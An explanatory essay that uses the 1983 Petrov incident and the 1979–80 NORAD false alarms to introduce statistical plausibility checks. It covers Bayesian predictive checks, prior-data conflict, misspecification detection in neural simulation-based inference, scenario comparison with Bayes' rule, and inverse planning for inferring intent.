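# Can AI systems recognize when their inputs contradict a plausible world model?

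## The 1983 false alarm and what the duty officer checked

A plausibility check tests whether at least one credible account of the world would produce the observations a system has just received. People make such checks all the time. A driver at motorway speed who sees the needle drop to zero suspects the speedometer, because the car can't plausibly be standing still. Machines that act on sensor readings, documents or messages need a similar check, because if they accept every input, they will act on the false ones too.

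A *world model* is whatever a system uses to predict what it should observe, from an explicit equation to knowledge held in the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). A *scenario* is a complete account of what is happening, including outside events, the state of the sensors and the aims of the people involved. "The car is moving and the speedometer has failed" is a scenario, but "the car has stopped" is only part of one because it leaves out whether the speedometer is working.

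Can learned systems make this kind of judgment and flag observations that fit no coherent account of events? Can they do so without dismissing reports that are strange but true?

The best-known human case comes from the Cold War. It is worth studying because the duty officer later explained his reasons, which can be divided into separate checks.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow from which the Soviet military watched for American missile launches. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

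The bunker took its data from Oko, a set of satellites with infrared sensors that looked for hot missile exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that radars around the Soviet border could see warheads only once they had risen over the horizon, which might leave the leadership fifteen minutes to decide. Satellites that saw the launch itself might extend this to thirty minutes. Petrov's center was responsible for validating the satellites' reports.

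Petrov described the night in a BBC interview, *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile. Alerts for a third, fourth and fifth followed, and the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. When nothing had landed twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

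Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and his co-authors calculated that a line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite then on watch, to the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would, if extended, have pointed at the sun at the moment the alarm sounded. The designers had chosen a grazing view through the atmosphere so that the air would absorb stray infrared light, but high clouds sit above most of that air. Near the equinox, with the sun, clouds and satellite in line, the clouds could act as mirrors and reflect far more light at the sensor than the usual diffuse glow. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer counted one launch after another. The three authors call this explanation a guess, though a good one, and it agrees with the official investigation as the *Washington Post* later reported it. The Soviet Union also seems to have acted on the same diagnosis.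 The next year it apparently began to keep a backup satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of glare.

### Where the accounts differ

Nearly everything we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov, who kept silent for a decade. The two main interviews, from 1999 and 2013, stress different things. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 of "a funny feeling in my gut" and gave his famous reason, "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles" (quoted by Sweeney, 2022, in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). In the 2013 BBC article, he dwells on how suspiciously clean the alert was and does not give the number of missiles as a reason. Both accounts are old memories, so they can't be treated as a transcript of his thinking that night.

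The accounts also disagree about when he made up his mind. Physics Today reports that he suspected a false alarm from the start and held to that view through the four launches that followed. But his well-known reason, that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, depends on having seen all five. One missile on the screen might be a glitch or the start of a salvo, so a decision at the first siren must have rested on distrust of the system or on the expectation that a real attack would show many missiles at once. Five launches spread over several minutes are stronger evidence of a false alarm, because the rest of a salvo should have appeared by then. This kind of check becomes more reliable as time passes, but Petrov had little time.

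According to the BBC's interview, Petrov rang headquarters to report a fault, which contradicts the popular version in which he kept the alarm to himself. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's account suggests that officers there were already calling him for more information. If so, his superiors already had the alarm, and his contribution was to judge how credible it was.

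The BBC says a report of an attack would have made Soviet retaliation "almost certain". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who wrote the sunlight explanation with two co-authors, disagrees. In Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018), he describes the Soviet procedure as "wait and see". He says an unrecognized false alarm would at worst have led to a preliminary command that readied the forces without firing anything. Several layers of command stood above Petrov's bunker, and each had its own chance to spot the error. Podvig's account is probably the better one, because he argues from how the Soviet command worked, while the BBC simply asserts its version. Some caution is still in order, since in 2000 he and his co-authors called the launch arrangements of the time unclear, and he grants that nobody knows what would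 have happened.

None of this makes Petrov's judgment less interesting. It was correct, he made it under pressure, and the computer had made the opposite one.

### Three checks

According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov had three reasons for doubting the alarm: five missiles seemed an odd way to start a war, he did not entirely trust the newly installed system, and ground radars had not corroborated the launches. These are different kinds of check, and they can fail separately.

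A first strike makes sense only if it stops the victim from striking back. In 1983 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had hundreds of missile sites, each of which would have needed a direct hit. Five missiles would have left nearly all of those sites intact and guaranteed a devastating reply. If the Americans had begun a war and the satellites were working, Petrov should have seen a screen full of launches, but he saw only five. Asking whether an attacker would act this way would also have helped in October 1960, when an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a mass Soviet attack. The Soviet Union was unlikely to launch one while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

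Petrov's argument ruled out only a rational, all-out first strike, so its strength depended on how fully he had considered what else an adversary might be trying to do. Five missiles could also have meant an accidental launch, a rogue commander, or an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership before it could give orders. Soviet planners took that last possibility seriously enough to build Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system, as a safeguard against it.

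Petrov was unusually well placed to judge whether the sensor was trustworthy. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time tuning Oko's software, and the system had gone into service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready. A faulty sensor was therefore a plausible explanation even before the siren went off. He also doubted the alarm because the detected target had passed all 28 or 29 "security levels", and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. If every level worked on the same infrared signal, a bright enough reflection could satisfy all of them at once, so passing them all would be little stronger evidence than passing one. Oko's program did report an attack, but that falls well short of proving that any algorithm would have done so.

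Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, later concluded that the system could apparently detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches. He was referring to missed launches, and a false alarm is the opposite error. Even so, the system's reports deserved the least trust when they showed only a few missiles.

No independent source confirmed the warning. If radar could detect warheads only in roughly the second half of their flight, the screens would have been blank for the first quarter of an hour whether or not the attack was real, so blank screens would have been evidence against an attack only after that. Accounts also differ on who reported seeing nothing. Most refer to ground radar, but the BBC describes a "group of satellite radar operators" who told Petrov they had registered nothing. If those operators were watching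 data from the same satellites that raised the alarm, their report was not independent of the warning.

None of the three checks alone settled whether the alarm was false. Petrov told the BBC that he had never been absolutely sure and that he thought the odds were 50-50.

### Two American alarms

American warning staff faced their own false alarms a few years earlier, and these are much better documented. The main warning center was NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defense command in Colorado. It analyzed data from all the sensors and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon, at a backup site in Maryland and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that in 1979 warning officers held 1,544 routine conferences about odd signals and another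 78 about signals that might have threatened North America, none of which came from an attack. The main safeguard was to check for a missile with two kinds of sensor, which the military called dual phenomenology. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and radars then tracked a solid object in flight, so a natural event that fooled one was unlikely to fool the other.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), says that data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. It says that attack simulation software being used for testing had "inexplicably" crossed over to the regular display, and that NORAD's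 commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

Petrov's first check would have been almost no help here. Planners had written the test to resemble the Soviet first strike they expected, so it matched everyone's expectations. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that officers had rehearsed for this kind of attack. The timing left a little room for doubt, since relations with Moscow were fairly calm that week and, as Wright says, some people were skeptical from the beginning, but nothing on the screen looked wrong.

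Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Staff at SAC and the Pentagon had direct feeds from some of the sensors, and within sixty seconds they saw readings that were inconsistent with a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working normally and showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on the way. Brown wrote that staff reached a firm conclusion less than six minutes after the first alarm. But he was writing to reassure a president, and other records fit badly with his account. The National Security Archive summarizes later documents as showing that, eight minutes after the screens lit up with 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". Whichever timeline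 is right, the evidence that refuted the alarm came from the sensor feeds rather than the display.

The alarm of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip worth less than fifty cents. To confirm that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace random zeros with twos in the messages to random command posts, so 000 might become 002 in one place and 200 in another.

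Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the early hours of 3 June minute by minute. At 2:25 SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 2:31. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen, which had shown no missiles until then, showed 200 submarine-launched ones. A few minutes later it listed 220 land-based missiles as having "already impacted", although the officers reading it were sitting in the Pentagon and their telephones still worked.

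Hart and Goldwater list the three observations that persuaded the command posts within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing. The numbers followed no logical pattern or sequence that a missile launch would produce. And different command posts were seeing significantly different things. Only the first of these needs a satellite or a radar. The other two come from the messages alone, because no attack, sensible or crazy, makes 200 missiles turn into 2,020 missiles of another type while a second headquarters sees none. (The chip does not explain everything. One screen showed 9,000 missiles in a brief episode on 28 May and another showed six on 6 June, and neither number is what stray twos would give. NORAD also failed to make the suspect circuit go wrong again under test.)

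The alert lasted about 33 minutes, continuing even after the error was recognized. About two minutes in, SAC had already ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Afterwards, SAC instructed its duty officers in writing that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Previously, this independent check had depended on an officer thinking of it.

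### Unfamiliar, improbable, incoherent

"That can't be right" can mean at least three different complaints about a piece of data, and they are easy to confuse.

An input is *unfamiliar* if it is unlike past data. Snow is unfamiliar to someone who grew up in the tropics and sees it for the first time, but it is real and makes sense to anyone who knows about winter.

An input is *improbable* if it is unlikely under a stated model. Four sixes in a row from a fair die have a probability of 1 in 1,296. Luck is a good explanation for such a run, and so is a loaded die. We can't tell which from the low probability alone, because any other particular sequence of four throws of a fair die is just as unlikely.

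An input is *incoherent* if every scenario under consideration explains it poorly. Suppose a person standing still on a bathroom scale gets readings of 70 kilograms, then 7, then 700. No scenario that assumes a working scale explains these readings, because a person's weight can't change that way. A scenario in which the scale is broken does explain them, so scenarios have to include the state of the sensors.

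The three alarms differed in how familiar and how coherent their inputs were. The glare that fooled Oko was unfamiliar to its designers, who had built no defense against it, but the computer turned it into an ordinary-looking launch report. Petrov doubted the report because it was incoherent. Five missiles fitted neither peace with a working satellite nor a deliberate first strike, but they fitted a faulty satellite fairly well. The 1979 display was familiar from exercises and seemed coherent until someone compared it with the sensors, which had detected no launch. The 1980 numbers were incoherent even without such a comparison.

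Nobody had ever seen a real first strike, and one was very unlikely on any given night. A filter that rejected everything unfamiliar or improbable would therefore have rejected the warning the system was built to give. Incoherence is a better reason to doubt a reading, but "the sensor is broken" can explain any reading, including a true one. Senators Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry. They wrote that the controllers had quickly recognized the June data as nonsense, but asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

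## Measuring how surprising data are under a model

Petrov's remark about five missiles was an informal claim that a real first strike would be very unlikely to involve so few. Statisticians call the formal version of this reasoning model criticism. They use it to check whether a model could have produced the data at all, whereas most statistical work takes the model for granted and estimates its unknown quantities.

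The standard tool is a predictive check, which compares the observed data with data the model would generate. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), every predictive check needs a distribution to draw artificial data from, a function that reduces a dataset to a single number, and real data to test. Most disputes in the field are about which distribution to draw from and which number to compute.

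### Box's check

The statistician George Box proposed the classic version in 1980. A Bayesian model has two parts. The likelihood, p(y | θ), gives the probability of data y for each possible value of an unknown quantity θ, the parameter. The prior, π(θ), gives the plausibility of each value before any data arrive. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives a distribution over datasets, the prior predictive distribution:

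m(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) π(θ) dθ

On its own, the value of m for the observed data means little, because when there are many possible outcomes each of them is improbable. Box therefore compared it with the values that the model typically produces. His check reports

p = P( m(Y) ≤ m(observed) )

where Y is a dataset drawn from the model. To compute p, an analyst draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates a dataset with it, works out m for that dataset, and repeats this thousands of times. The fraction of simulated datasets that are no more probable than the real one is p. If the model is correct, p is (for continuous data) equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst who rejects every model with p below 0.05 will therefore reject a correct one 5% of the time.

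When a die lands on six four times in a row, the result of Box's check depends on whether the analyst applies it to the sequence or to the number of sixes. All sequences of four throws of a fair die are equally probable, so the check on the sequence returns p = 1, which means no surprise. Four is the least likely number of sixes, so the check on the count returns p = 1/1,296.

### Five missiles, with numbers

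Suppose the number of missiles in a first strike follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the median be 1,000 missiles and the standard deviation 0.5 in log10, so that about two thirds of strikes use between 316 and 3,162 missiles. These figures are invented for illustration. The log10 of 5 is about 0.7, which is 4.6 standard deviations below the median's log10 of 3. The probability of five missiles or fewer is then about 2 in a million, so Petrov's argument looks overwhelming.

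If the model instead gives 5% of the weight to limited strikes, with sizes spread evenly from 1 to 10 missiles, half of those strikes involve five missiles or fewer. The probability of seeing five or fewer then rises to 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.5%. This ten-thousandfold increase comes from a part of the model that nobody has any data on.

| Assumed model of a first strike | Probability of five missiles or fewer |
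|---|---|
| All-out strikes only, spread 0.5 | about 2 in a million |
| All-out strikes only, spread 1.0 | about 1.1% |
| 0.1% limited strikes, the rest all-out with spread 0.5 | about 0.05% |
| 5% limited strikes, the rest all-out with spread 0.5 | about 2.5% |

The conclusion depends on the assumed tail of the distribution. A value like 2 in a million is only as reliable as the modeler's knowledge of the rarest kinds of attack, however precise it looks.

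The table gives the probability of a salvo this small or smaller. Box's formula, taken literally, gives different answers. Under the all-out model with spread 0.5, any particular number of missiles above about 14,100 is at least as improbable as exactly five, because the lognormal spreads little probability over many large values. Together those large salvos have a probability of about 1%, so p is about 1%. If the analyst uses the logarithm of the count instead, p falls to about 4 in a million. If the model also gives limited strikes a 5% probability, five becomes one of the most likely individual numbers, and p for the count rises above 95%. The simple tail probability is the better choice here because Petrov was bothered by how few missiles there were.

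### What a small value leaves open

A small p shows that the data and the model fit badly. It doesn't give the probability that the model is wrong, as Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) warn in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*. In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) likewise say that these values measure surprise rather than evidence. In the missile example, 2 in a million is the chance of so few missiles given an all-out strike and a working satellite, not the chance that the alarm was real. Sunlight on clouds, an accidental launch or an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership could each explain the bad fit, and the check can't distinguish them. To do that, an analyst has to assess how well each scenario predicts the data and how likely each was beforehand.

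A check also can't detect anything that its test statistic, the number it computes from the data, doesn't measure. Under the all-out model above, about 27% of strikes would be larger than the 2,020 missiles on SAC's display in June 1980, so a check on salvo size would not have flagged that false alarm. A check would have caught the jumping numbers and the disagreement between command posts only if someone had thought to measure them.

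When analysts compute many statistics, some will look odd by chance. A correct model will fail at least one of twenty independent checks 64% of the time if each check has a 5% false alarm rate. Evans (2007), in *Comment*, therefore asks analysts to pick the relevant checks before they see the data, rather than "going on a hunting expedition for defects". This keeps false alarms down, but the checks then cover only failures that somebody imagined in advance, and Oko's designers had not imagined the glare.

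### Checks that use the data twice

Box's check depends heavily on the prior. If an analyst knows little and spreads the prior very widely, the model can produce almost anything, so hardly any dataset will look surprising. In 1984 Donald Rubin kept Box's procedure but changed how the artificial data are generated. Irwin Guttman had suggested the same change in 1967, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended the method in 1996 to measures of misfit that depend on the parameters as well as the data (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019, *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*).

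In Rubin's version, the posterior predictive check, the analyst first fits the model to the observed data to get a posterior, an updated distribution over θ. The analyst then draws values of θ from the posterior, simulates a replica of the dataset with each one, and computes the chosen measure of misfit for every replica. The p-value is the fraction of replicas that fit at least as badly as the real data.

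The objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice. Fitting pulls the model toward the data, so the check finds that the two are close. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, point out that the resulting p-values tend to stay away from 0 and 1, so wrong models pass. Moran and her co-authors show this in a regression with 100 coefficients and only 50 synthetic data points. When they made the prior loose, the model fitted the noise and estimated the coefficients badly. The posterior predictive check still accepted the model, but a check against fresh data rejected it.

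Rubin defended his version as "Bayesianly justifiable", a phrase that Moran and colleagues quote. Given the model and the data, p is an ordinary posterior probability about what a repeat of the experiment would look like. It can be correct as such even if p would not be spread evenly over many repeated experiments, which is a requirement from a different school of statistics. Evans adds that people use the phrase "double use of the data" too freely. Computing a posterior and then finding its peak technically uses the data twice, but nothing is wrong with that. The problem arises when an analyst fits a model to one aspect of the data and then tests it on the same aspect.

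This defense correctly explains what the number means, but it does little to help someone whose overfitted model has just passed. The practical remedy is to split the data, fit the model to one part and check it against the other. Moran and her co-authors prove that, under standard conditions, this holdout check raises false alarms at the intended rate. They also show that correcting the older check's p-values afterwards fixes its false alarm rate but doesn't make it better at detecting wrong models. Splitting leaves less data for fitting the model, and *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that this may make a wrong model harder to detect.

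A warning system's model usually exists before the alarm comes in, so each new alarm is fresh data, an advantage most data analysts lack. Double use returns if the operators adjust the model to fit the alarm before judging it. For example, an officer might see five missiles, conclude that the Americans must favor small strikes, and then no longer find the number odd.

### A bad model or a bad prior

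Evans has a more basic objection to Box's check. A Bayesian normally believes that the data came from one particular value of θ, not from m, which only averages over uncertainty about that value. A small p from Box's check can therefore have two causes. The data may be surprising at every value of θ, in which case the model is wrong, or some values may fit well but have been given hardly any weight by the prior. Statisticians call the second case prior-data conflict.

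Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov worked out in 2006 how to test for the two separately. Their method relies on a sufficient statistic, T, which is a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on θ. The prior predictive distribution then splits into two factors:

m(y) = p(y | T) × m(T)

The factor p(y | T) doesn't involve θ or the prior, so it can test the model alone. The factor m(T) can then test the prior.

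Suppose a coin thrown 20 times lands heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row. If the throws are independent and the coin's bias θ is constant, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, so given ten heads, all 184,756 possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias. Only two of them have a single switch between heads and tails, so the probability of such an order is about 1 in 92,000. This result is evidence against the model of independent throws under any prior on θ. If the ten heads were well mixed among the tails, the model would pass this check, but an analyst who had been sure that the coin lands heads nine times in ten would still have a prior-data conflict.

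The model has to be checked first, because asking whether the prior favored the wrong values of θ over the right ones makes sense only if some value fits the data. A failed model needs new structure. For a failed prior, Evans (2019), in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning*, suggests trying progressively weaker priors from a series ranked in advance until the conflict disappears.

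In the missile example, if the model contains only all-out strikes, five missiles are surprising however its scenarios are weighted. The analyst should then look for a missing scenario, such as a faulty satellite. If the model includes limited strikes but gives them a weight of 0.1%, five missiles are easy to explain as a limited strike, but the probability of five or fewer is still only 0.05%. This is a prior-data conflict, and the analyst should reconsider whether limited strikes are that rare.

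To check the prior, Evans and Moshonov applied Box's formula to T alone. Their result can change with how the analyst expresses T, much as the missile result changed between counts and logarithms. Nott and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far the data move the analyst's beliefs from prior to posterior, and comparing that with how far simulated datasets move them. An unusually large movement signals a conflict. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (Chakraborty, Nott and Evans, 2022) adapts the method to simulators that have no formula for the likelihood.

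### Neural networks trained on simulations

Many scientific models can simulate data but have no usable formula for the data's probability. For example, a program can simulate an epidemic for any infection rate, but nobody can write down the probability of a particular case curve. Researchers now often train a neural network on thousands of simulated datasets, each paired with the parameter values that produced it. The network learns to estimate the parameters from the data and can then analyze a new dataset almost instantly.

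The simulator is the network's world model, and the network is trained only on the simulator's output. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that when real data differ from the simulations, networks extrapolate poorly and can give answers that are biased or too confident. Wrong models also harm conventional Bayesian methods, but more predictably. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, as data accumulate, these methods settle on the parameter value whose predictions are statistically closest to the truth. A network's answer, by contrast, may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian calculation, according to Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) in *BayesFlow 2*.

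In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured how much contaminated data distorted a network's answers, using a psychological model of how quickly people make simple decisions. They compared the network's answers with those of a slow but trusted method using the same model. On clean data the median discrepancy was 0.25. When they contaminated 10% of the data with very fast responses, like those of someone guessing, it rose to 2.66. Very slow responses, like those of someone whose mind had wandered, raised it only to 0.55. The network's output can look normal despite these discrepancies.

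Their remedy is a predictive check on what the network computes internally. One part of the network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, its learned summaries. During training, an extra penalty pushes the summaries of simulated data toward a standard bell-curve distribution. When real data arrive, the check compares their summaries with those of simulated data using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two collections of points. It needs a similarity function that is high for points close together and near zero for points far apart. Then

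MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If A and B come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for sampling noise. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers compute the MMD for many fresh batches of simulated data and use the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

In the reaction-time experiment, the MMD was 0.45 on clean data, 1.18 with slow contamination and 2.68 with fast contamination, and the errors increased in the same order. But in general, the size of the MMD is a poor guide to the size of the error. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4, using a narrow range of styles. When the network also received the digit's label, unusual styles gave an MMD of 0.165 and an average error of 0.896. The unseen digit 9 gave an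 MMD of 2.47, fifteen times as large, but a smaller error of 0.693.

The choice of test statistic matters here too, although the network now learns the statistic. In a simple test, the network needed only two summary statistics to estimate two averages. With two, the MMD detected a wrong prior but not wrong assumptions about the noise, while with four it detected both. However, the network with four summaries also made larger errors when the noise assumptions were wrong, because it was sensitive to features that the network with two ignored.

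The most realistic test used a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany. The researchers ran the MMD check on data from three altered simulators, each missing one component. Given a single time series, the check detected missing interventions 99.8% of the time, a missing model of case reporting 78.9% of the time and a missing carrier stage 63.1% of the time. Given five series, it detected nearly all the altered data. It did not flag the real German data for March and April 2020, and the researchers concluded that their model was well specified. That seems too strong, because the real data were a single series, and with a single series the check failed to detect the missing carrier stage more than a third of the time.

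### The tools in 2026

Standard software now includes checks of this kind. Kühmichel and colleagues compare three packages and list detection of wrong models as a feature of BayesFlow and sbi, but not of NeuralEstimators.jl. How to correct for a wrong model is less settled. One approach is to add outliers to the training simulations, which makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

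Chatha and colleagues object that the MMD is too noisy unless many complete datasets are available, and a pandemic produces only one. They return to Box's check, training a second network on simulated data to estimate m(y) directly. They then compute p as the fraction of simulated datasets with a lower estimated m(y) than the real dataset. The check doesn't need parameters fitted to the real data, so it avoids using those data twice.

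In a test on 1,000 artificial epidemics in which people caught a disease, recovered and stayed immune, the check rejected this correct model 3.6% of the time at a 5% threshold. It rejected each of two clearly wrong models only 42% of the time. In one, the risk of infection never changes, and in the other, nobody ever stops being infectious. Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error after fitting would have been worse, picking the constant-risk model in 90% of trials and never the correct one.

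The most telling failure involved real data from a 1971 influenza outbreak on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. The disease infected 273 of the 284 inhabitants, and 92 fell ill twice. Chatha and his co-authors checked seven models of the outbreak, and the check did not reject even the baseline model, in which nobody can catch the disease a second time. The researchers suspect that noise or the large number of data points explains this. The choice of data probably matters too, because the network received only average case counts over three-day windows, which don't show who fell ill. Anyone with the full records could see that the island had more cases than people. When the researchers compared the seven models with one another on the same case counts, they found strong evidence against the baseline.

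## Comparing scenarios and inferring an adversary's intent

Researchers saw the weakness of the baseline influenza model only when they compared it with other models, and missile warnings need the same kind of comparison. A first strike is unlikely to involve only five missiles, but a warning of five would still be evidence of a first strike if it were even less likely under every other explanation. An officer who doubts a warning therefore needs another explanation for it, and some idea of how likely the data on the screen would be if that explanation were true.

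The main scenarios are a real attack, a fault in the sensors or computers, and someone deliberately feeding the system false signals. An analyst should also reserve some probability for causes nobody has listed. Sunlight on high clouds was one such cause in 1983, at least for Oko's designers.

### The odds of an attack in 1983

Bayes' rule gives the odds between two scenarios once data arrive. With A for an attack, F for a false alarm and D for the data, it reads:

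P(A | D) / P(F | D) = [P(A) / P(F)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | F)]

P(A) / P(F) is the odds of an attack versus a false alarm before anyone looks at the data. P(D | A) / P(D | F), the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely the data are under an attack as under a false alarm.

Suppose that on any one shift an attack has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a false alarm 1 in 100. These numbers are only illustrative, and the one for an attack is very high: with one shift a day, it would mean a 3.6% chance of a nuclear attack every year. Suppose also that an attack would show exactly five missiles with probability 0.005, as in the earlier model that gave limited strikes 5% of the weight, and that a false alarm would do so with probability 0.1. Then the odds of an attack are

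(0.0001 / 0.01) × (0.005 / 0.1) = 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

The missile count, Petrov's famous reason for doubting the alarm, raises the odds of a false alarm by a factor of only 20. The remaining factor of 100 comes from false alarms being so much more common than attacks. With these numbers, an officer could have been fairly confident that the alarm was false as soon as the first siren sounded, before having a missile count.

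Now suppose the same alarm comes during a crisis, when the probability of an attack is 1 in 100 per shift. Engineers have also fixed most of the faults, so only 1 shift in 1,000 has a false alarm. Without the missile count, an attack is ten times as likely as a false alarm. The count still divides the odds of an attack by 20, which leaves them at 1 to 2, so the probability is one third. Part of the increase comes from the better sensor, because a strange reading is harder to dismiss when the instrument rarely fails.

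Petrov later recalled putting the odds of an attack at 50-50. If the missile count favored a false alarm by a factor of 20, he must have thought an attack 20 times as likely as a false alarm before he considered the count. That hardly fits with his distrust of the system, so he probably just meant that he was unsure.

The false-alarm rate is the easiest of the four numbers in the calculation to estimate, because warning staff can count false alarms, as NORAD did in 1979. Nobody has a record of nuclear first strikes to count, so estimating the probability of an attack requires political judgment. Estimating the probability that an attack would consist of five missiles also requires judging what the attacker wants.

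### Causes nobody listed

Comparing an attack with a known kind of false alarm can give a badly wrong answer if the real cause is neither. Suppose Oko's engineers believe that a fault produces between one and ten false launches, with each number equally likely, which would give the value of 0.1 used above. If the screen then shows 60 launches, their fault model makes that impossible, so Bayes' rule makes an attack certain, even though 60 is also a very unlikely number for an attack.

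A reserve hypothesis for unlisted causes prevents this. For example, the analyst might assume that such causes raise an alarm on 1 shift in 1,000 and are equally likely to produce any number of launches from 1 to 1,000. The analyst then compares the scenarios by multiplying each one's probability per shift by the probability of 60 launches under that scenario.

| Scenario | Probability per shift | Probability of exactly 60 launches | Product |
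|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.0001 | 0.00028 | 0.000000028 |
| Known fault | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted cause | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The attack now makes up 2.7% of the total. With five launches on the screen, the reserve would hardly matter, because the known fault explains five launches so well.

A drawback of this reserve is that an officer who keeps it would never believe the satellites on the launch count alone. Even if the screen shows 1,000 launches, a typical number for an all-out strike, an unlisted cause is still about 30 times as likely as an attack. Evidence from another sensor can change that. Suppose radar would report incoming warheads 90% of the time in a real attack, but only 0.1% of the time if an unlisted cause had fooled the satellites. A radar report would then multiply the odds of an attack by 900, making an attack about 30 times as likely as an unlisted cause.

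This works only because the analyst assumes that an unlisted cause that fooled the satellites probably won't fool the radars too. If the analyst lets the unlisted cause explain every sensor reading equally well, no evidence can overcome it. The size of the reserve is also a guess, and I see no way to avoid that, since past surprises are few and are a poor guide to the next one.

The analyst can't judge how likely deception is to produce a warning of five missiles without first specifying the deceiver's goal. Someone hoping to provoke a Soviet launch would fake hundreds of missiles, while someone covering for a real attack would want the attack to look like a fault in the warning system.

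### Working backward from actions to goals

All of these calculations used assumed probabilities for how likely a given adversary was to take each action. An intent model, the part of a scenario that describes what an adversary wants and which actions would serve that aim, can be used to compute those probabilities.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the standard approach. Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would have led someone to choose them. The observer assumes that the agent usually, though not always, picks actions that serve its goal well:

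P(a | g) = exp(β V(a, g)) / Σ exp(β V(a′, g))

V(a, g) measures how well action a serves goal g, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent. β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the actions given each goal into the probability of each goal given the actions.

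Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to do this with ordinary planning software, which finds cheap sequences of actions that reach a goal. For each possible goal, the planner looks for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If leaving out the observed actions would have cost the agent a lot, the goal predicts them well. Write c(G, O) for the cost of reaching goal G with the observed actions O and c(G, not O) for the cost without them. Then

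P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])

In one of their examples, a walker on a grid can move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per step. There are three possible destinations, and the walker's first step is up. Suppose M is three squares directly above the start, and L and R are three squares to the left and right of M. Reaching M takes 3 steps if the walker starts by going up and 5 otherwise. Reaching L or R takes 6 steps either way. With β = 1, the step up has a probability of 0.88 if the goal is M and 0.5 if it is L or R. If all three destinations were equally likely beforehand, M now has a probability of 47% and the others 27% each. The step is on a shortest route to all three, but it favors M because only a walker heading there would need extra steps after starting in another direction.

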